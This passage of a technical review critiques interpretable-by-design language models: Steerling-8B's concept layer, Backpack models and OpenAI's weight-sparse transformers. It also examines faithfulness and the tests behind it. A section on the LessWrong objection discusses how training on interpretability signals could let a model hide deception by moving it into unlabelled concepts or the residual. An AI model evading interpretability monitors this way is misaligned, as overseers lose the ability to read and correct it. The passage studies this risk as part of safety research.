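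Here $L$, $U$ and $R$ are the labelled, unlabelled and residual terms of the logit. The metric rose from 0.36 to 0.52 even though the new direction was unrelated to the concept's meaning. So neither an exact decomposition nor a high contribution alone proves that an explanation is faithful.

One of their formal conditions, agreement, requires an attribution to predict the effect of an intervention, and they say this kind of layer satisfies it perfectly. If a user raises a concept's value and holds the residual fixed, the logit changes by exactly the predicted amount. But the output layer is linear, so the effect of adding any vector to the final hidden state is just as predictable. If the user recomputes the residual after the edit, the logit doesn't change at all.

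When Steerling-8B is not being steered, deleting the concept layer and passing $h$ straight to the output layer would produce the same text. For the same reason, Kulkarni and colleagues did not class their steering device for image generators as inherently interpretable. Unlike that device, Steerling-8B's concept layer was present throughout training, so the case for faithfulness has to rest on the effects of training.

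Madsen and colleagues also argue that a fixed concept list protects against a known weakness of post-hoc methods, in which two equally good models can give contradictory explanations. But the list fixes only the concepts' names. Each training run still learns its own directions for them, so two runs could produce the same text and assign different contributions to the same concept.

### Whether training makes the model use its concepts

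The reply to this objection is that the residual wasn't always available during training. Madsen and colleagues applied dropout to it, which randomly removes values, at a rate of 0.1 in pretraining and 0.3 in mid-training (a further 150 billion tokens after the first 1.2 trillion). Without the residual, the model has to predict words from the concept parts, and its predictions would be poor if the concept directions were arbitrary. They also used teacher forcing, which replaces some of the model's concept estimates with the annotated ones.

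Teacher forcing alone doesn't guarantee this. When both parts are forced, the unlabelled part is set to $h$ minus the labelled part, so the sum is again $h$. Teacher forcing does seem to matter in combination with dropout. In a trial with a smaller model, Madsen and colleagues let teacher forcing of the labelled concepts decay to zero instead of to 50%. Benchmark scores stayed the same, but a 1-to-5 rating of how well each concept's direction matched its name stalled near 2.6, compared with about 3.7, so the annotated concepts evidently shape the directions.

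Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post announcing the model, describes a more direct test. When the developers removed the residual from the trained model, its scores on several standard benchmarks fell only slightly. This is the best evidence that the two concept parts provide most of what the model needs.

Training without a residual reduced performance much more. In another small-scale trial, Madsen and colleagues found that the prediction error stayed well above that of the normal design throughout the run. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most sensible of four endings to a passage, levelled off at 31%, compared with 36% for the normal design. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its gain over chance. Madsen and colleagues therefore kept the residual.

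The two results are compatible, since a model may need the residual to learn but not to predict. The training signal for word prediction has to travel back from the output layer to the rest of the network, and the developers block it from passing through the unlabelled part. Without the residual, the signal may only be able to pass through the labelled part.

The measured concept contribution was 0.851 after pretraining and 0.876 after mid-training. Guide Labs reports a similar figure, over 84%. These figures combine labelled and unlabelled concepts, and the model has three times as many unlabelled concepts (about 101,000) as labelled ones (33,732). A user who wants to read the explanation needs to know the labelled share, but it cannot be determined from the total, because 0.876 is equally consistent with a labelled share of 0.80 or 0.05.

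The formula can also exaggerate the role of concepts. Suppose the labelled part contributes 10 to a logit, the unlabelled part -10 and the residual 5. The concept contribution is 20/25, or 0.8, although the two concept parts cancel out and the final logit equals the residual's contribution. Even without cancellation, a small residual can determine which word the model writes. If concepts add 9 to the logits of both "cat" and "dog" while the residual adds 1 to "cat" alone, the concept contribution for "cat" is 0.9, but the residual accounts for the entire difference between the two logits.

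### What people rated in the label study

The concept labels come from Atlas, an automated system in which a language model tagged millions of passages and then named clusters of similar tags. A cluster can have a fluent name even if its tags don't belong together, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people.

For each concept $c$, they listed the words $w$ that were most over-represented in its passages, measured by

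$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

A word that is 20 times as common in the concept's passages as in the whole collection has a lift of 20. In the first phase, nine annotators saw word lists for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They wrote a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. The average rating was 3.52. Of the 303 responses, 55% gave a 4 or 5 and 17% called the list incoherent or noisy.

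In the second phase, which covered 34 concepts, eight annotators rated how well several names fitted the same lists, without knowing where the names came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 and the names written by other annotators 3.50. A name borrowed from a similar concept scored 2.72, and one from a neighbouring concept in a library classification scored 2.08. The gap between 3.98 and 2.72 shows that Atlas's names fit their own concepts and not just the general subject area. The advantage over human names means less, because the language model had seen 50 to 100 of the cluster's tags when it chose a name, while the human writers had only the word list.

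The annotators judged words from the training text, and their ratings would have been the same if nobody had trained the model, so the study provides no direct evidence about Steerling-8B's units. The blind phase covered only 34 of 33,732 concepts, so the study also can't show whether individual names are accurate, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge.

A concept can be named correctly but assigned to the wrong passage. A separate model, trained on the tagged passages, assigned concepts to the whole training collection. On held-out text, the language model Mistral Small rated these assignments 2.94 on average, where 2 means weakly present and 3 moderately present, compared with 3.50 for the concepts derived directly from tags. Mistral Small had also written the tags and the names, so it might share their errors. On a sample of 50 passages, humans rated the tags and the concepts derived from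 them about 0.4 points higher than Mistral Small did, which is reassuring about those earlier stages.

### Whether the units match their names

Two metrics concern whether a unit responds to the right text. One is the concept loss, which measures how far the model's concept probabilities lie from Atlas's annotations. The reported loss is 0.002, averaged over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. In the held-out test, the annotating model assigned about eight concepts per passage. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022, which also rounds to 0.002, so the rounded figure can't be used to tell good detection from none.

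Guide Labs report a more informative number, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts. A case where the concept is present therefore has a 96.2% chance of scoring higher than one where it is absent, so the units clearly carry some information about the concepts. But if the AUC compares concepts within one passage, an average of about 1,300 absent concepts would still outrank each true one. A few very badly ranked concepts could produce that average, so it doesn't mean that most detections are poor. Still, 96.2% is less impressive for 33,000 concepts than it would be for ten.

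Another metric, called "known concept alignment", assesses a unit's effect on the output. Madsen and colleagues multiply a concept's direction by the output weights to find the tokens whose scores it raises most. Mistral Small then rates from 1 to 5 how well those tokens fit the concept's name and description. The pretrained model averaged 3.73, where 3 means a partial match with significant noise and 4 means a good match with minor noise.

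They present this as a property that no training objective directly supervises. That is correct for pretraining, but the score isn't very surprising. When the model has to predict a passage from its annotated concepts, directions that favour words common in passages with those annotations help it do so. The teacher-forcing trial fits this explanation, since alignment was much worse when the model saw fewer annotated concepts.

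Mid-training included a loss that comes closer to training the metric itself. The developers injected a concept's direction into the model and penalised it for giving little probability to the concept's characteristic tokens $\mathcal{T}_c$, which they again chose by lift:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{express}} = -\log \sum_{y \in \mathcal{T}_c} p(y)$$

averaged over the injected positions. One easy way to reduce this loss is to turn the concept's direction towards the output weights of those tokens, which would also raise its alignment score. After mid-training, alignment is therefore no longer an independent test. The effect seems to have been small, because the score rose only from 3.73 to 3.77, and the steering phases, the stretches of mid-training that used this loss, took up just 360 steps near the start. The pretrained model's 3.73 remains the cleaner evidence.

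Alignment also tests what a unit does when it is active, but not what activates it. A "sports" unit could favour all the right words and still respond partly to the gender of the people in the text, an example Madsen and colleagues use to explain leakage. They introduced teacher forcing partly to prevent leakage, but reduced teacher forcing to zero by the end of mid-training so that the model would learn to work from its own estimates. None of their metrics would reliably show whether leakage then increased.

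### Tracing an output to the prompt

Madsen and colleagues define a prompt token's importance as the drop in an output token's logit when a mask token replaces the prompt token. An ordinary language model rarely encounters mask tokens, so the drop might only reflect how badly it handles unfamiliar input. The measure is better suited to Steerling-8B, which learned to generate text by filling in masked tokens. The developers also masked parts of the prompt during instruction fine-tuning so that the model would continue to handle such inputs well.

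The scores they compute are not these drops, however. They use integrated gradients, a method that moves from the mask token's embedding $T_{\text{mask}}$ to the real token's embedding $T_i$ in $S$ small steps and adds up the model's sensitivity along the way:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} (T_i - T_{\text{mask}})^\top \nabla_{T^{(s)}} \ell_y, \qquad T^{(s)} = T_{\text{mask}} + \frac{s}{S}(T_i - T_{\text{mask}})$$

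Halfway along the path, the model receives a list of numbers midway between those for "masked" and, say, "Paris". The model was trained on the two ends of the path but never on such blends, contrary to Madsen and colleagues' description of the path as running through states the model was trained on.

If only one token moves at a time, the blends don't matter much, because with enough small steps the score approaches the drop in the logit. But implementations usually move all the tokens together, since that requires far fewer runs of the model, and then the blends affect how the credit is divided among the tokens.

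Take a prompt with two important words, and let $a$ and $b$ go from 0 (masked) to 1 (present). Suppose one model's logit is $ab^2$ and another's is $a^2b$. Both are 1 when both words are present and 0 when either is masked, so the two models behave identically on every prompt made of real and masked tokens. When both words move together, integrated gradients give the first model scores of

$$\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \frac{1}{3} \quad\text{and}\quad \int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = \frac{2}{3}$$

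and the second model the same scores in reverse. Masking either word alone gives a drop of 1 in both models.

The published formula is consistent with either way of moving the tokens. The developers illustrate the scores with an example output but don't compare the scores with the measured drops. This comparison would be simple for Steerling-8B, since replacing each prompt token in turn takes one extra run per token.

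### Tracing an output to training data

Guide Labs promises to show "the training data [that] drove the output" and where the model's knowledge "originates". Madsen and colleagues make a much weaker claim, that their method finds training passages that resemble the output. They expressly do not claim that those passages influenced it.

To search for training passages that match an output passage, the system averages the output passage's hidden states into a list of 4,096 numbers. A small network with about 15 million parameters converts this list into 1,024 numbers, in the format of a separate embedding model based on Qwen3-Embedding. The system then looks for the nearest matches among the stored embeddings of about 11 billion training passages.

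Madsen and colleagues say that such a search is meaningful by construction when retrieval uses the same encoder that feeds the model's predictions. Their own index doesn't meet this condition, because a different model produced the stored embeddings. The small network translates between the two, and any translation error affects which passages count as similar.

In the published accuracy test, the developers searched for 1,000 passages from the 808-gigabyte index and found the original among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compressing the index reduced search accuracy only slightly. The test doesn't cover the translation from Steerling-8B's hidden states, let alone influence.

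A similarity search would also return close matches for a paragraph written by a person. If Steerling-8B gives the wrong date for a battle, the search will probably find passages about that battle, including some with the correct date. These passages can help a user check the date, but they may not be the source of the error. To show that a passage caused the output, the developers would have to estimate what the model would have written without training on it. They consider the usual method intractable at their scale. The release post's wording is therefore misleading.

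### Steering before and after mid-training

The developers steer the model by adding a concept's direction to the hidden states in several layers before the concept layer. They tested this with 72 randomly chosen concepts. For each concept, the model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and Mistral Small gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The last column shows the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

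| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept described in prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering clearly works, since it raised the concept score from almost zero to over 1. It also expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but produced noticeably worse text. A quality score of 1 means the text is understandable but has issues such as awkward phrasing or repetition. Mid-training improved both scores, but the overall result only matched what the pretrained model achieved from a written description.

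In the pretrained model, when Madsen and colleagues added the direction for a concept, the unit with that concept's name stayed near zero at every steering strength for about a third of the concepts. This can happen because each concept has two separate sets of learned numbers, one that detects it in the hidden state and one that represents it in the output, and nothing in pretraining required the detector to respond to an injected direction. They attribute the failure to the lack of steering during training, so they added another loss in mid-training that rewards the unit for activating when they inject its direction.

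A smaller comparison helps separate the effect of these steering losses from the effect of more training. After 10 billion tokens of mid-training on a mixture rich in mathematics, the concept score was 1.208 without the steering phases and 1.244 with them, so most of the improvement from 1.072 came from ordinary training. The steering phases improved quality more, from 0.989 to 1.139. With steering, the harmonic mean of the two scores was 1.189 in this short run, slightly better than the final model's 1.148. The final run used a different data mixture, which may explain the gap, but part of the benefit may also have faded during the long ordinary training that followed the steering phases.

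These results are only weak evidence for the explanations. Researchers can also steer ordinary language models by adding directions to their hidden states. Madsen and colleagues note this, although they also write that steering isn't possible in other existing models. Since the injected direction passes through several layers before it reaches the concept layer, the exact sum at that layer doesn't predict what the steered model will write. Even if steering towards "finance" produces text about finance, the finance unit may have contributed little to a paragraph about banks that the model wrote without steering.

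The benchmark covers only steering towards a concept. For suppression, the developers found that subtracting a concept's direction doesn't work well. When they subtracted "academic and commercial publishing", the model became more likely to write unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The direction had been lowering the logits of those words, so subtracting it raised them. The developers now lower only the logits that the direction raises. This fix is sensible, but the original failure shows that a concept's direction can have effects that its name doesn't suggest. An exact list of contributions would include those effects under the label "publishing".

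### Whether interpretability improves with scale

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with a concept layer and fitted curves to four metrics: concept contribution, concept loss, known concept alignment and independence loss, which measures overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts. They used both diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens as Steerling-8B does, and ordinary models that predict the next token. All four metrics improved with more training compute in both families. Curves based on compute alone explained 49% to 75% of the variation between models ($R^2$). Curves that treated the number of parameters and the number of training tokens as separate variables explained 62% to 94%.

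The compute budgets the developers list for models with a concept layer run from $10^{19}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of 31, although they describe the range as three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, nearly 250 times the largest of these budgets, so the predictions for it are extrapolated far beyond the listed range.

| Metric | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
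|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

The first two predictions are fairly close. Madsen and colleagues emphasise that Steerling-8B did better on the independence loss than the compute curve predicted. But the other curve fits the small models much better (it explains 94% of the variation, compared with 75%), and the measured overlap is two and a half times what that curve predicts. The measured values also come from the mid-trained model, which had steering phases and a revised independence loss that the smaller models didn't have.

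The trend seems real, but greater size may not improve interpretability in the way the claim suggests. All the models used the same 33,732 labelled concepts. In the smallest architecture on the developers' list, the concept layer takes up about 89% of the parameters, and each hidden state has only 320 numbers to represent the concepts, compared with 4,096 in Steerling-8B. Part of the improvement may occur only because the concept list was too large for the small models. Testing concept lists of different sizes could distinguish this effect from a more general benefit of size.

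The same problem affects the claim that a concept layer reduces performance by only a small, fixed amount. Madsen and colleagues estimated the prediction error that each type of model would approach with unlimited compute. For next-token models the estimate was 1.86 without the concept layer and 1.19 with it, and for diffusion models it was 2.66 and 1.94. Taken literally, these estimates imply that, with enough compute, models with the layer would predict text better than models without it. The developers attribute this to the oversized concept list, which hurts the smallest models most and makes the curve too steep. This explanation is plausible, and the curve predicted Steerling-8B's error quite well (2.61 against a measured 2.72). But if the curve is too steep for this reason, it can't show that the reduction in performance stays fixed. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on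 the same data would provide a direct comparison.

### The late rise in overlap

More compute did not steadily improve the separation of Steerling-8B's concepts during pretraining. The independence loss stayed near zero for about two-thirds of the run, then rose sharply to a peak of around 2.7, which means the labelled and unlabelled concepts increasingly carried the same information. Over the same period, concept contribution rose as the model routed more of its predictions through concepts.

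Madsen and colleagues attribute the problem to two training schedules. By the time it appeared, the training procedure was masking most of each text and giving the model fewer annotated concepts. The timing fits this explanation, but they did not test it by changing one schedule at a time. The problem had not appeared in their small trials, which is a further reason for caution about using small models to predict how large ones will behave.

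| Stage | Independence loss | Concept contribution | Known concept alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.907 | 0.851 | 3.73 |
| Mid-trained | 1.546 | 0.876 | 3.77 |
| Instruction-tuned | 2.863 | 0.893 | 3.81 |

Mid-training reduced the overlap, but fine-tuning the model to follow instructions raised it above its earlier peak. The developers acknowledge this and suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in conversations, where the answer can involve different concepts from the question. The overlap makes a labelled concept's contribution harder to interpret. If labelled and unlabelled units both represent "finance", the list of labelled concepts understates how much finance mattered, and suppressing the labelled unit may leave the unlabelled one active.

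The loss is also an imperfect measure of overlap. Like the penalties in the earlier image generators, it detects only linear relationships. Because it uses covariances, it depends on the size of the values as well as how closely they are related. Halving all the values in both parts would cut the loss to a sixteenth without reducing the correlation between them. The figures therefore have no natural scale, and a moderate drop such as the one in mid-training is hard to interpret.

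### The objection to training on interpretability signals

A reader of the release announcement objected to the whole approach in *Steerling-8B*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. The post describes the loss that ties units to labelled concepts as an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", AI safety researchers' name for training a model on the signals they use to monitor it. Such training could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

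The objection is right about the concept loss, because a model can learn to report concepts without relying on them much. Sun and colleagues' text generator did this when they trained it without an adversary. But the strong version of the objection doesn't fit the evidence for Steerling-8B. Injecting concept directions changes the text in the intended way, and the model still performs well without its residual, so the two concept parts have a causal role, at least together.

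Steerling-8B's concept loss and independence loss are both training objectives and metrics. Another training objective pushes the residual towards zero, which raises concept contribution, and the steering loss favours alignment. Good scores on these metrics show that training met its objectives, but they are poor evidence that the explanations are true, because the model could improve many of these scores without becoming easier to understand.

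The usual worry behind the name is that a model will learn to hide something. Nothing in Steerling-8B's training so far seems to reward hiding, since the concept loss only trains the model to match Atlas's annotations. That could change if developers take one of the next steps Madsen and colleagues propose and reward a model for which concepts it uses to decide, as well as for what it writes. If they penalised a "deception" unit, for instance, the model could earn the reward by deceiving less, or by moving the same information into unlabelled concepts or the residual.

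## Models made readable by their structure, without concept labels

All the concept layers described so far need labels before training, and any error in those labels becomes part of the model. Some developers instead restrict the structure of a language model so that its parts are simple enough to study, and they name the parts only after training. They usually start from the transformer, the standard network for language models. Its attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with layers of neurons that process each token separately.

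### Backpacks

In an ordinary transformer, the hidden state after "CEO" depends on the whole preceding text. A change that stops the model from assuming that a CEO is a man may therefore work in one sentence and fail in the next. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, wanted a model in which a single change would apply in every sentence. Their model learns 16 lists of numbers for each token, called sense vectors, which stay the same in every context. The hidden state at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all tokens so far:

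$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i}\ \sum_{s=1}^{16} \alpha_{s,i,j}\; C_s(x_j)$$

Here $C_s(x_j)$ is sense $s$ of the token at position $j$, and $\alpha_{s,i,j}$ is the weight it receives. The logit of a candidate token $y$ then splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_{j \le i}\ \sum_{s=1}^{16} \alpha_{s,i,j}\,\big(C_s(x_j)^\top W_y\big)$$

The term in brackets is a fixed number for each combination of sense and candidate token. Because the weights can't be negative, a sense that favours "she" over "he" can never favour "he" over "she", and the context determines only how much weight the sense gets. Steerling-8B's logits also split exactly into a sum, but they would do so for any concept directions. In a Backpack, the sum restricts the model, which has no residual and no other way to produce an output.

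The model learns its senses without labels for their meanings, so Hewitt and colleagues interpreted them by listing the tokens that each sense favours most. Sense 3 favours likely next words, such as "cutter" after "pizza" and "rate" after "interest". Sense 14 of "build" favours "bridges" and "wall", and sense 7 of "Apple" favours "macOS" and "iCloud". Senses with the same number tend to have similar roles for different words, possibly because one small network produces all the sense vectors.

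They also compared the senses with human judgements of verb similarity. Similarity between the verbs' sense 14 vectors correlated at 0.50 with the human ratings, compared with 0.42 for word vectors from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. This supports reading sense 14 as a sense about verbs. A list of five top tokens is weaker evidence, because every sense affects the scores of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.

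### Turning down a gender sense

Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many profession nouns expresses a gender stereotype. For "nurse" it makes "She" more likely and "he" less likely, and for "developer" it makes "she" less likely. To reduce the bias, they multiplied this sense by a number below 1. They then gave the model prompts with one profession each, such as "My CEO said that", and divided the probability of the likelier pronoun, "he" or "she", by that of the other, so an unbiased model would score 1.

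| Model | Change | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 7.02 |
| Transformer | Gender direction removed from the profession's word vector | 6.72 |
| Backpack | None | 4.34 |
| Backpack | Sense 10 removed | 2.88 |
| Backpack | Sense 10 scaled separately for each profession | 2.16 |

Removing sense 10 eliminated 44% of the Backpack's excess over 1, and scaling it by the amount that worked best for each profession on separate prompts eliminated 65%. The intervention clearly works better than the one on the transformer, but that was a simple baseline, and Hewitt and colleagues call the setting limited.

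The remaining ratio of 2.88 shows that much of the bias lies outside sense 10. Some of it may come from the other 15 senses of the profession word. The network that sets the weights also takes "nurse" as input, so it could give more weight to senses of other words that favour "she". Sense 10 isn't purely about gender, so turning it down affects other words too. For "nurse" it favours "professional" slightly more than "She", and for "developer" it also suppresses "corruption" and "HR".

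Users can also steer a Backpack towards a topic by giving more weight to senses that favour words related to it. At the strongest setting, a classifier found the requested topic in 35% of texts, compared with 7% without steering. A slower method for steering an ordinary transformer reached 38%, but it reduced text quality much more. Its texts scored 0.41 on a measure of similarity to human writing, where 1 is best, compared with 0.83 for the Backpack's.

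### What the sum leaves unexplained

The sum shows which senses produced a prediction, but not why they received their weights. In the largest Backpack, a transformer with 124 million parameters computes the weights, and it is as hard to read as any other transformer of that size. Suppose the model continues "The film was not good. It was" with "boring". The sum might show that a sense of "not" contributed most to the logit of "boring", but not how the network worked out that "not" applied to "good". In response to doubts that a sum of word senses can handle negation, Hewitt and colleagues say that the network could recognise the negation and set the weights accordingly. That is plausible, but the negation would then be recognised inside the transformer, which is the part of the model that is hard to read.

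The hidden state of the largest Backpack contains 768 numbers, and 48 tokens have that many sense vectors. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that, with that many independent vectors, a sufficiently complex network could use them as arbitrary building blocks, without regard to their meanings. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1 for each sense, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

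"Backpack Language Models" answers the question of whether Backpacks are inherently interpretable with "No, but we believe no architecture is." It claims only that changing a sense vector has a predictable effect, which is useful if that sense is specialised enough for the purpose.

The largest Backpack has 170 million parameters, including the 124 million in the network that sets the weights, and takes about 1.4 times as long to run as an ordinary transformer with 124 million. The two predicted held-out web text about equally well (perplexity 20.1 against 20.2). The Backpack was better at predicting the last word of long passages (37.5% against 34.9%) and worse on a grammar test (76.3% against 81.9%). Hewitt and colleagues did not train an ordinary transformer with 170 million parameters, so it is unknown how the two compare at equal size. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*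 (2023) applies the same formula to Chinese characters.

### Training with most weights at zero

A Backpack leaves the transformer inside it unchanged. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the transformer itself easier to follow. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron interacts with many others. Many researchers suspect that such networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. This is called superposition.

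Gao and colleagues discourage this by allowing each neuron only a few connections. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The model starts dense and usually reaches its final sparsity halfway through training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A table of how likely each token is to follow the previous one remains dense, but it is easy to read.

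They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. To find the part of a model that performs a task, they use a procedure called pruning. It treats each neuron and each attention channel as a node, along with each point where a layer reads from or writes to the shared list of numbers that connects the layers. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. Pruning gives every node $i$ a switch $m_i$ that is either 1 or 0 and replaces the node's value $x_i$ by

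$$x_i' = m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average over the training text. Freezing a node at its average removes whatever it contributes to a particular prompt, which is one form of ablation (disabling a part to see what changes). An optimiser then looks for switches that minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping a node. The remaining nodes and edges are the circuit. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token.

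### The circuit that closes a string

A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Gao and colleagues published the complete circuit for choosing the closing mark, and it has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The node count is high for such a small mechanism because even a neuron that reads one number and writes another counts as three nodes and two edges.

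1. Two neurons in the first neuron layer read the opening token. One is positive for either kind of mark, so Gao and colleagues call it a quote detector. The other, the quote type classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Their results go to channels 985 and 460 of the shared list.
2. An attention head in layer 10 determines which earlier tokens to copy from. It compares a "query" at the current position with a "key" at every earlier position. The key here comes from the quote detector, so it stands out at the opening mark.
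3. The query is always about the same positive number, so the head always looks for an opening mark.
4. The head copies a "value" from the position it has found. This value comes from the quote type classifier, and its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the key times the query is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at the other 19 tokens. The head then puts $e^5/(e^5+19)$, or 89%, of its attention on the opening mark. If a double opening mark has a value of 2, the head outputs about 1.8. If the model adds this output to the logit of the double closing mark and subtracts it from the logit of the single one, the double closing mark gets 97% of their combined probability. A single opening mark has a value of -2, so the single closing mark gets the 97% instead.

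Gao and colleagues also tested parts of this description on ordinary training text. Disabling the query increased the model's prediction error by 0.000147, while replacing it with a constant increased the error by only 0.000026, so a constant reproduces about four-fifths of the query's effect even outside the task. On the same text, some of the circuit's nodes responded only to the concept in their description, but others did not. The circuit uses only nine of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons and its key and value channels to the rest of the network, so the description covers what these parts do for this task but not what the other 32 edges do.

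### A circuit that predicted a mistake

Another circuit determines whether a Python list should close with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for one. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, so the circuit should misclassify a long nested list as flat.

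The complete, unpruned model made this mistake. Gao and colleagues also got it to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Long lists caused errors in similarly capable dense models too. The description correctly predicted errors on inputs that Gao and colleagues had not used to find the circuit, which is stronger evidence than finding a small circuit that performs its task.

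They edited the bracket circuit manually, though, removing parts they judged redundant and rescaling others to compensate, and they warn that such rescaling can hide superposition. They studied three circuits by hand and chose them for their apparent simplicity. They are confident about the string circuit and "reasonably confident" about the bracket circuit, but they call the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, only partially interpretable.

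### Circuit size compared with dense models

In their main comparison, Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a dense model that predicted training text equally well. At the same task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. A larger sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights had even smaller circuits and predicted text better.

Their main measure of size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models almost by definition. In a dense model, a circuit of 20 neurons reading from 20 channels has about 400 edges, because nearly every weight is nonzero. The same 40 nodes in a sparse model might have only 40 edges. Fewer edges do mean fewer connections for people to interpret, but a 16-fold difference in edges doesn't show that the sparse model performs the task with 16 times fewer parts.

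*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) is a replication that counts nodes instead. Drori trained small two-layer models on children's stories and tested them on three English tasks. On two tasks involving pronouns, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. So the main result largely holds with a fairer count and different data.

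### Sufficient and necessary, but perhaps not faithful

Gao and colleagues argue that their circuits are both sufficient and necessary. A circuit is sufficient if the model still performs the task when every node outside it is frozen at its average. It is necessary if freezing only the circuit's nodes ruins performance, as it did in their models.

Sufficiency isn't an independent test, because the pruning procedure searches for sufficient circuits. A circuit can also pass both tests without being faithful. Suppose one mechanism adds 3 to the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, and two other nodes add 4 and -4, which cancel out. The total is 3, so the model answers correctly. Pruning could keep just the node that adds 4 and freeze everything else. This node is sufficient, since it gives the right answer alone. It also looks necessary, since freezing it leaves $3 -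 4 = -1$ and the model answers wrongly. But the circuit leaves out the mechanism that usually decides the answer.

Drori found several signs that this happens in practice. One came from a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Nothing in the training text teaches this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. So a small circuit with high accuracy may be partly a product of the pruning search.

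Drori also compared the behaviour of nodes before and after pruning. In the complete model, one attention head focused on the name in the sentence, but in the pruned model it attended to all tokens equally. Another node responded to male names in the complete model and to female names after pruning. Labels based on the pruned model would wrongly describe what such nodes do in the complete model.

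The most telling experiment used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A model can get the pronoun right by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. The two rules agree when the names differ in gender, as they did in all the prompts Drori used for pruning. The full model was right on 89% of mixed-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs produced circuits that reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender, which means they implemented only the second rule.

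These results are a serious problem for the pruning method, but Drori doesn't take them as evidence against sparse training. Drori froze nodes at zero instead of at their average because this usually gave smaller circuits, and concedes that using averages might have given more faithful ones, though with around 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues also tested parts of their descriptions of the string and bracket circuits on the complete model, and Drori's objections don't affect that evidence.

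A reply to Drori's post suggests a stricter test. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an adversary disables whichever combination of the others does the most damage. In the example above, the adversary would leave the node that adds -4 active, and the circuit would fail. Gao and colleagues regard their own tests as incomplete and say that their circuits don't fully meet a standard called causal scrubbing. This standard requires that an irrelevant node's value can be replaced with any value the node takes in normal use, not just its average, and that any two values an explanation treats as equivalent can be interchanged.

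### Cost, and the link to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense matrices. Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build leading models this way. A follow-up post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to train a special model as a disadvantage that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

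They therefore want to use sparse models to explain dense ones. To do this, they train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" at each layer that translate the internal values of one into those of the other. The training objective favors matching the dense model's usual predictions even when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

In one experiment, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quote. Gao and colleagues changed the quote type channel in the sparse model as if the string had opened with a single quote, and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In another experiment, they tried to make the dense model treat a line that began with "return" as if it began with "while". A "while" line should end in a colon, and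 the probability of a colon rose, but less steeply than the probability of a single quote had in the first experiment.

The paper describes these results as preliminary, and they cover only two hand-picked channels in a small, four-layer dense model. They show that the dense model contains a direction that controls the type of quotation mark, but they don't show that the model closes strings with the same circuit.

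### Naming the parts afterwards

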